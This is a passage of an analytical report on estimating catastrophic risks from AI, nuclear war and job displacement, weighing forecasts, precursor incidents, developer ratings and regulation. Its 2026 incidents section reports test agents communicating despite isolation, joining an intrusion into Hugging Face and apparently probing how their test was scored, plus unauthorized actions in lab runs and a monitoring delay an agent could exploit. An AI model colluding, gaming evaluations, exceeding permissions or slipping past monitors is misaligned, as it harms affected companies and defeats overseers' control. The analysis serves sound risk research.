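If they always happened together, it could be as low as 10 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the panel's forecasts under the first assumption and almost none under the second. The study describes its figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

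### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show the reasoning behind such a number in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the argument for the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
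| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
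| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His total was about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. Two people who disagree about the total can use the list to find which premises they disagree on. Someone who thinks that companies will fix any system that misbehaves can give the fifth premise 5 percent instead of 40, which lowers the total to about 0.6 percent.

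Modest changes to every premise have a much larger effect. A doubtful reader might choose 40, 60, 15, 40, 15 and 90 percent, which multiply to 0.19 percent. A worried reader might choose 80, 90, 70, 80, 70 and 95 percent, which multiply to 27 percent. Neither reader gives an extreme answer to any question, yet their totals differ by a factor of about 140, almost as large as the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group.

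Reactor engineers could look up how often pumps fail, but Carlsmith had no such records for most of his premises, and few will accumulate. We can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. By his own figures, the first four premises have a 14 percent chance of all being true, which leaves an 86 percent chance that nobody can ever test his 40 percent estimate for the fifth. If all four do come true, there will be only one trial, which cannot distinguish 40 percent from 10 or 80. The third premise compares the difficulty of two engineering problems, and it is hard to name an event that would settle it. The sixth is partly a moral judgement about which futures would be terrible.

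Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered whether the step-by-step method others had used for cybercrime would work for loss of control, and concluded that it fails at every stage. Analysts have no established way to split the risk into measurable steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of whether a model tends to misbehave are still too immature to provide the missing numbers.

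They also decided against fault trees and event trees, because these begin with an identifiable failure and control could be lost gradually. For example, a company might let an AI agent change a little more of its own code each month while tired reviewers checked a little less of it, without any single failure. Published descriptions of developers' safeguards also mention a 30-minute delay in monitoring, so an agent that took one action a second could take 1,800 actions before anyone noticed the first.

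### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates, because a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's opinion is not enough. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

Forecasters have found no usable reference class for losing control of AI. They have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI much more capable than humans or lose control of it. They also lack an adequate theory. Some forecasters estimate when such an AI will be possible by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much weaker than the physics behind an asteroid forecast, and it doesn't address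 whether people would lose control.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of ordinary forecasts can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The two would give identical forecasts for any event with a probability of 1 percent or more, but the second would call a one-in-a-million danger a 1 percent danger, overstating it 10,000-fold.

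Under the logarithmic score, each forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then behave differently on only one question in 100, and the difference in their average scores is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary by much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. To detect the difference reliably, one needs a number of forecasts of the order of

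1/0.01⁴ = 100 million.

This calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores whenever the true probability was at least 1 percent, and most of the luck would cancel. The perfect forecaster's average advantage would be about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, and the variance of the difference would be about the same. A 95 percent chance of coming out ahead would then take about

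1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000 forecasts.

If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,100 questions would be enough to detect this kind of exaggeration, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call it undetectable. But nobody has a record of 1,100 such forecasts about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes would still apply to a record of forecasts on other subjects.

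They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The scoring rule may also raise the estimates. Someone who finds one in a million and 2 percent equally believable gets the best expected score by answering 1 percent, which is the average. This is less clearly a bias, since expected harm also depends on the average.

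### Replies to the critique

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. A number lets others see what someone expects and hold them to it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the estimated chance of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling it out.

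Hickman also argued that numbers expose people's reasoning. In her example, one person gives AI a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and another gives it 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person thinks that such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and would then raise the estimate to one in 1,000. But these figures are inconsistent, because that path alone contributes

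0.01 × 0.001 = one in 100,000,

ten times the person's total. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her argument, because the stated figures expose the mistake, as they did in the ransomware model.

Numbers are therefore useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. They make forecasters accountable only if someone can later check whether the event happened, as was possible in Ukraine. The study of sceptics and concerned forecasters defined one form of catastrophe as a collapse lasting at least a million years, so nobody will ever be able to confirm that forecast.

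Short-term forecasts can be scored sooner, but so far the scores have not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no relationship between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters'.

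Another reply is that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can say with confidence which policies increase it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could call the forecasts unreliable and also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

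An unreliable estimate doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Suppose an official gives the sceptics' 0.12 percent a 90 percent chance of being right and the concerned group's 20 percent a 10 percent chance. The combined estimate is

(0.9 × 0.12) + (0.1 × 20) ≈ 2.1 percent.

Almost all of this comes from the view that the official considers unlikely, just as the possibility of a mistake can dominate a very small calculated risk. One weakness of this argument is that someone who predicts an alien landing could also demand a 10 percent weight, and the official would need a reason to refuse. The official can't cite the concerned group's poor record of predicting extinctions, because nobody has a record of that.

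The official may not need the concerned group's figure. The sceptics' 0.12 percent is about ten times the chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km will hit the Earth by 2100, and governments pay for surveys to find such asteroids. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. This supports precautions of modest cost, but it can't justify expensive ones, because the 0.12 percent figure is no better derived than the 20 percent one.

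These estimates also don't specify how people will respond to the danger. An asteroid forecast gives the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who agree on everything about the technology could still give different probabilities if only one expects governments to act in time.

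### The incidents of 2026

Analysts might try to base forecasts on precursors, which happen before a catastrophe and can be counted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the intrusion and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed to be directed mainly at finding out how the test was being scored.

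The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. Because people regained control, this was an accident rather than a loss-of-control catastrophe. It was also a precursor, since a catastrophe could begin the same way with agents that were harder to stop.

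The incident is strong enough evidence about the early steps to reject an estimate of one in a million for the chance of agents coordinating to leave a test environment. It is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen. For most purposes it counts as one event, because the agents were communicating and so were no more independent than the three reactors at Fukushima. The participation rate of 58 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 61 percent only if each agent is treated as a separate trial.

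Repeated tests give something closer to a rate. The UK AI Security Institute examined 122 runs in 2026 and found unauthorized actions in 10 of them. That is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. Another laboratory could repeat the tests and find the figure wrong, so it could be a defensible estimate of how often those models take such actions in those tests.

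To turn the laboratory rate of 8.2 percent into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would need to know how often agents outside the laboratory face similar situations and the chance *q* that an unsanctioned action leads to a catastrophic loss of control. Suppose that people give agents a billion tasks a year and the 8.2 percent applies to all of them, which makes 82 million unsanctioned actions. With that same laboratory rate, we should expect a catastrophe about every 12 years if *q* is one in a billion, but about every 12,000 years if *q* is one in a trillion.

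The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't narrow this down much. If *N* unsanctioned actions in a year have caused no catastrophe, the rule of three puts *q* below about 3/*N*. With the same number of actions next year, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as

*N* × 3/*N* = 3.

*N* cancels out, so the bound is the same whether there were 82 unsanctioned actions or 82 million. Counting precursors more carefully cannot improve the bound unless someone finds another way to estimate *q*.

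Reactor analysts could estimate *q* from the failure rates of the remaining safeguards. There are no comparable records for an AI agent that has started to act without permission. Its remaining obstacles might include monitoring software, staff who can shut it down, and the security of other companies' computers. An agent capable enough to get past one of these may be able to get past them all. *q* also changes with each new model and safeguard, so a value measured this year could be badly wrong next year.

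*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between a composite score of models' behaviour and their failure rates in the researchers' own simulations. This correlation is not a probability of losing control in the real world.

### What "very low" commits a developer to

Developers usually rate the risk from misaligned models in words such as "very low" or "low". For example, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used "very low" for the risk that misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe. People who are more worried also use words, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human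 extinction warning*.

A developer that calls a risk "very low" avoids false precision when nobody can defend a number, but readers can't tell whether the developer means one in 100 or one in a million. Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent.

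The difference matters because there are many models. Suppose developers release 20 advanced models a year for ten years, and each has the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Chance for each model | Chance of a catastrophe from 200 models |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02% |

Most people would probably accept "very low" as a description of a one-in-2,000 risk. A company could therefore rate the risk from each of its models "very low" without contradicting an employee such as Hubinger who estimated a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade.

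In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf objects that the predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. The same objection applies to reassuring estimates such as "very low". No incident short of a catastrophe could show that such an estimate was wrong, and even a single catastrophe would not be conclusive, because events with a very low probability sometimes happen.

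A developer could commit to more than a rating without claiming to know the probability. It could say which period and which uses of the model the rating covers, and which observations would raise it from "very low" to "low". If the developer had said in advance that it would raise the rating if agents broke out of a test environment, outsiders could have checked after July 2026 whether it did.

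## Structural risks: nuclear escalation and labour displacement

A developer can rate the risk from its own model, but structural risk doesn't come from any one model. Nuclear war and mass job loss are two possible structural harms, and both are hard to estimate. There is no useful record of how often nuclear wars start, although one would be unmistakable if it happened. Job losses show up in monthly payroll data, but there is no clear threshold at which they become a catastrophe.

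### Building a yearly rate for nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. When they wrote, this had happened once in 72 years, but they don't accept one in 72 as the yearly rate, because in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons and it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. If the 1945 case doesn't count, the rule of three shows only that the yearly chance is probably below about 4 percent.

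In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to do better by splitting one path to war into four steps. An initiating event raises tension between the United States and Russia. It grows into a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting escalates to full-scale nuclear war. From the historical record, Hellman took a rate of 0.06 initiating events a year and a one in three chance that each becomes a crisis. He had no record for the last two steps, so he gave each a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The lowest and highest results are

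0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002 and 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005,

or between one in 5,000 and one in 200 a year. Hellman regarded this range as a lower bound, because it covers only one way for a war to start.

Baum and colleagues object that the first two numbers come from only three initiating events in about 50 years, and that there could easily have been one or five. But the product of the two numbers stays the same as long as only one event became a crisis. Three events give (3/50) × (1/3) = 1/50, and six give (6/50) × (1/6) = 1/50. The product does depend on the number of crises, and one crisis in 50 years is a very small sample. The 95 percent interval for the crisis rate runs from about one in 2,000 years to one in nine years.

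### Which crises and close calls count

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, later replaced the first two steps with a single rate of one major crisis in 66 years. To turn this into a rate of nuclear war, an analyst needs the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, and participants in the Cuban crisis disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. The table treats Kennedy's figures as odds of nuclear war, although he may have meant any war.

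| Chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war | Yearly chance, counting one crisis in 66 years | Yearly chance, counting three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy, low) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 66 |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy, high) | 1 in 130 | 1 in 44 |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest. The absence of a war is slight evidence against the estimate in the bottom right-hand corner, because if that estimate were right, the world would get through three such crises without a war only one time in eight. An analyst who counts more crises should probably also assign them a lower average risk of war, because the additional crises will be milder than the Cuban missile crisis.

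Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. He reasons that 10 percent is too high, because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and that 0.1 percent is too low, because there would be about 15 major crises in a thousand years and at least one would probably end in war. He then takes the order of magnitude in between, much as Rasmussen's team did with the control rods. The lower bound depends on how dangerous the crises are. If Bundy was right, 15 of them would have only a 14 percent chance of producing a war. If major crises are the only route to war and come once in 66 years, a yearly risk of 1 percent implies that two-thirds of them end in nuclear war, which exceeds even Kennedy's higher figure.

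Close calls within a crisis are just as hard to quantify. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain ordered the torpedo armed and that another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers a launch probability of around 25 percent reasonable, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which the submarine never came close to launching.

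Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If each had an average chance of one in 100 of doing so, the yearly rate would be one in 120, but an average of one in 10,000 would make it one in 12,000. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 rules out only averages above about 5 percent. Historians disagree about which end of this range is more accurate, since some argue that many incidents came very close to war and others that none did. Andrew Bennett adds that lists of close calls are biased and incomplete because governments keep some records secret. Baum and colleagues describe 14 ways that a nuclear war could start but decline to put a probability on any of them, because they would have to guess too much.

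### Estimates from false alarms

False alarms provide more data than crises do. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. American warning staff hold a first conference when one sensor system reports a possible missile, and a second if another system confirms it. If they have high confidence in the warning, a third conference brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 first conferences a year. Second conferences took place in only three of those years, two in each.

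No false alarm has yet led to a launch, so Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the record. After *n* serious alarms without a launch, the average of the updated distribution is

1/(*n* + 2).

With no serious alarms on record, the average estimated chance of launching in response to the next one is one in two, and with four it is one in six. A country with fewer serious alarms would therefore get a higher estimate simply because its leaders had faced fewer tests. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, although paths they left out could make the total too low.

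The median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent and the interval runs from 0.001 to 5 percent. Excluding alarms outside a crisis therefore cuts the median by a factor of three, but the uncertainty within either estimate is far larger.

In the same model, the median falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to decide. That threefold difference could be roughly right even if both numbers are ten times too high, just as a comparison of two reactor designs can hold when both estimates share an error in the pump data.

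The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. The committee said that analysts often have only expert opinion for some parts of the problem. It thought relative risks might be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and that risk analysis methods could help with narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is. It considered the policy relevance of an overall estimate unclear.

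### AI in warning systems

AI could change several parts of Barrett and colleagues' model at once. In a crisis, the model counts even a first-level alarm as dangerous if staff can't resolve it before leaders run out of time. If resolving an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved is

e^(−*w*/*y*).

Suppose *y* is three minutes and *w* is 12, so the chance is 1.8 percent. AI that halved the time needed to check an alarm would reduce the chance to 0.03 percent. But if the other country used AI to prepare faster attacks, leaving six minutes, the chance would rise to 14 percent. If both happened, the effects would cancel out and the chance would remain 1.8 percent.

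The old records would also become less relevant. Past false alarms came from causes such as a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. AI might filter these out but make new kinds of mistakes. And the leaders who chose not to launch judged alarms without an AI adviser.

Researchers can observe how AI models behave in simulated crises. Lohn gives the example of an analysis in which models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. This is a frequency of advice, given a simulated crisis. A yearly rate of nuclear use caused by such advice would be

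(crises per year) × (chance that leaders consult the AI) × (chance that it advises nuclear use) × (chance that they follow the advice).

Suppose there is one real crisis in 50 years, leaders always consult the AI, and it advises nuclear use 95 percent of the time. If they follow such advice one time in 100, the chance of nuclear use on the AI's advice is about one in 5,300 a year. If they follow it half the time, the chance is about one in 105 a year. Running another million simulations would not help to choose between these estimates. Nor would it help to estimate how often real crises occur, because the researchers decide how many crises to simulate. Even the 95 percent figure may not apply today because, as Lohn points out, the simulations resembled the rivalry between two powers around 1960, while several powers now compete.

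### A well-measured gap in young people's jobs

Labour economists have far more data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

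The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not a loss of 19 percent of jobs. Suppose both groups start with 100,000 workers. If the less exposed group stays the same size, the exposed group has shrunk to 81,000. If the less exposed group has grown to 120,000, the exposed group has shrunk only to 97,200. The gap could also be too small to notice in national figures. If young workers in exposed jobs were 2 percent of all employees, a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent.

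The size of the gap also doesn't show what caused it. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16 percent decline, accept that these young workers are struggling but think AI is not the cause. Remote work is another possible explanation. People can do many of the jobs that AI can help with from home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners they would have to train remotely.

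Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of exposed jobs and 20 percent of less exposed jobs can be done from home, and that youth employment falls by 20 percent in those remote-capable jobs and stays the same in all others. Youth employment then falls to 84 percent of its old level in the exposed group and 96 percent in the less exposed group. This leaves the exposed group 12.5 percent behind the other, although AI has had no effect.

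The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern remains after controlling for remote work and interest rates, and after excluding the technology industry. This is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but the pattern could still be much smaller after controlling for it. The remote-work control is also less reliable if nearly all exposed jobs can be done remotely, because that leaves few office-bound exposed jobs for comparison. The update also extends Brynjolfsson and colleagues' work, so it isn't an independent check.

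Other studies are inconclusive. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one study that linked exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors up to 2024. Another found that hiring of early-career workers fell just after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, although some of the decline may have begun earlier, in which case that part must have had a different cause.

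### Catastrophes without a single event

Even if AI caused the entire gap, an analyst would still have to define "catastrophic labour displacement" before estimating its probability. A forecaster could estimate the chance that American unemployment stays above 20 percent for two years before 2040, and anyone could later check whether it did. But a country with generous benefits and stable politics might withstand that much unemployment, while another might collapse at 12 percent.

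Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to AI catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligent system wiping out humanity. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions until another shock causes a collapse that people can't recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route by imagining a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and the loss of rights have also weakened society.

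A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the yearly chance of a shock larger than size *s* is 1 percent divided by *s*², and a society collapses when a shock exceeds its resilience. With a resilience of 1, it has a 1 percent chance of collapse each year. If AI-related disruptions reduce its resilience to 0.5, the chance rises to 4 percent, and at 0.2 it is 25 percent, even though shocks are no more common. The shock that triggers the collapse might be a drought or a bank failure, and historians might never list AI as the cause.

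Decomposition is much harder here than for a decisive event. Kasirzadeh's scenario has five kinds of disruption, which can combine in 26 groups of two or more, and each group might do more harm than its members would separately. The order and timing could matter too. Murray and colleagues' method follows particular sequences of events, and they do not claim that it covers such diffuse harms.

The accumulative account has its own weakness, because Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out. Without them, almost any bad trend could count as a step towards collapse. The 19 percent gap might be an early sign of serious damage, or it might close as young people train for different work. More precise payroll data would not show which, because nobody knows how large a gap a society can withstand.

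### How structural change disturbs other estimates

Structural change can also alter the rates of other risks. The ransomware model assumed about ten gangs of ten people attacking small firms. If a million programmers lost their jobs and one in 10,000 turned to this kind of crime, the 100 new criminals would be enough for ten more gangs, and the expected damage would double. An analyst who updated the model only with new AI benchmark scores would miss the increase, because AI capabilities might not have changed.

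International tension changes rates even faster. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the nuclear risk in 66 years, which would make it nearly 80 times as dangerous as an average month. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the yearly chance of disaster rises from about 1 percent to 17 percent. At the higher rate, three years of war would pass without disaster 58 percent of the time, so surviving them would be only weak evidence against his figure.

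Shared causes also make disasters more likely to coincide. Suppose two hazards, such as a state-backed attack on a power grid and a false missile warning that leaders believe, each have a 0.1 percent chance in a calm year and a 10 percent chance in a tense one, and that one year in 20 is tense. Each then has an average annual chance of about 0.6 percent. If the two were independent, both would happen in the same year about once in 28,000 years. Because tension raises the chance of both, they would coincide about once in 2,000 years. If AI made half of all years tense, they would coincide about once in 200 years.

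An analyst with 30 calm years of data would not foresee any of this. The problem is smaller for asteroid impacts because political and economic changes on Earth don't alter an asteroid's natural orbit, though they could affect whether governments cooperate in time to deflect one.

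## What regulators, developers and insurers do without a defensible number

The European Union asks AI developers to estimate risks that nobody yet knows how to estimate well. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause "systemic risk", or large-scale harm to society. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the code requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a document on how they manage these risks. Signatories must model how a systemic risk could lead to harm, then estimate the harm's probability and severity. These estimates can be in words or numbers, so a company can call a risk "moderate" without giving a probability.

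The code leaves "state of the art" undefined, perhaps because the field is so new. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrower systems, before the most advanced general-purpose models appeared. A fixed list of methods might soon be out of date, but without one, two companies could rate the same model differently and both claim to comply.

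### How the definition changes the answer

A separate part of the AI Act classifies uses of AI as prohibited, high-risk or minimal-risk. A company whose system is on the high-risk list can sometimes avoid the resulting duties by arguing that the system poses no significant risk. The company therefore has a reason to prefer a low risk estimate, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* how much freedom the law gives it to produce one.

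The Act doesn't say what event the probability refers to. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation in 10 million, and people have 50 million conversations with it each year. The chance of harm is one in 10 million per conversation. But we should expect five harmful conversations a year, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99 percent.

A company can also choose how to treat uncertainty. If it tests 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, it can report the observed rate of zero or the upper bound of 0.3 percent given by the rule of three. Over 50 million conversations, its estimate could therefore be zero harmful ones or as many as 150,000.

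Gasiola and colleagues call the deliberate choice of a convenient method "risk hacking". A company that reports the observed frequency has a reason to test very little, because a short test will probably find nothing. If regulators required the upper bound on the frequency instead, the company would have a reason to test more, because 100 harmless conversations would give a bound of 3 percent and 10,000 would give 0.03 percent. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions.

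The Act also leaves open how to combine probability with severity. Multiplying them gives expected harm, and by that measure a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths equals ten deaths every year. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first. For example, it bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, however likely the harm is. Regulators then don't have to estimate probabilities for systems that could do little damage, but this approach can miss small harms that add up across millions of users.

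### Developers' limits

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve developers had published for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. Most developers did worse on setting a risk tolerance, the greatest risk they would accept. Meta scored highest on this at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13, and almost all the others scored below 10.

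None of the twelve stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity. xAI set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept, so the definition is as ambiguous as a "very low" risk rating.

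Some frameworks also assessed a developer's risk relative to competitors' models. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might relax its required safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If each company reasoned this way, the total risk could keep growing.

The scores cover what companies wrote in 2025, which may differ from what they do. The scores also depend on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20. The pattern across topics is more informative. A company that copied the best practice found among the twelve companies would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, possibly because companies can adopt audits and oversight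 boards from other industries, while researchers are still working out how to analyse the risks of advanced AI.

Vague limits are also hard to enforce. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Other industries set numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose similar limits for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but they recommend that companies base most decisions on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than the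 harm it will cause.

The risk threshold would help to decide where the capability threshold should go. Suppose a company will not add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. It believes that two groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. The model can then raise each group's chance by at most

0.0001 / 2 = 0.00005,

from one in 100,000 to six in 100,000. The company would look for the level of ability that gives this much help and require stronger safeguards before a model reaches it. But if 20 groups make an attempt each year, a model just below that level would add one in 1,000 to the yearly risk, ten times the company's limit.

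Because errors like this are likely, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the threshold might require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The threshold would still let a company treat cyberattacks and biological attacks consistently, and would stop it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable. The company could still lower its estimate to stay under the threshold. One remedy is to have different people estimate each step, so no one person controls the total.

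Even with reliable estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit also has to suit the range of risks it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a developer split its risks into 100 categories and applied a limit of one in 10,000 to each, it could accept a total risk of nearly 1 percent.

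### Estimates in bands

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The gaps between levels widen because damage from AI could spread from one part of society to another. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario, which lets others inspect their reasoning.

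Bands make small disagreements disappear, but they also hide differences that could change a decision. A scenario with a chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and a death toll between 700 and 40,000, has an expected toll anywhere from

0.0001 × 700 = 0.07 to 0.001 × 40,000 = 40 deaths.

The top of this range is about 570 times the bottom. The range widens when assessors combine steps. Three steps that each have a chance between one in 100 and one in ten give a combined chance between one in a million and one in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues tell teams that disagree to choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the danger. A team that does this at every step could overstate the combined chance considerably.

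Bands can't settle large disagreements either. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. Those estimates are two bands apart, and choosing a band doesn't require any better evidence than choosing a number.

### Scenarios and underwriters

Assessors can assign a band only to a danger that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", in which one team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their probabilities and costs. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process.

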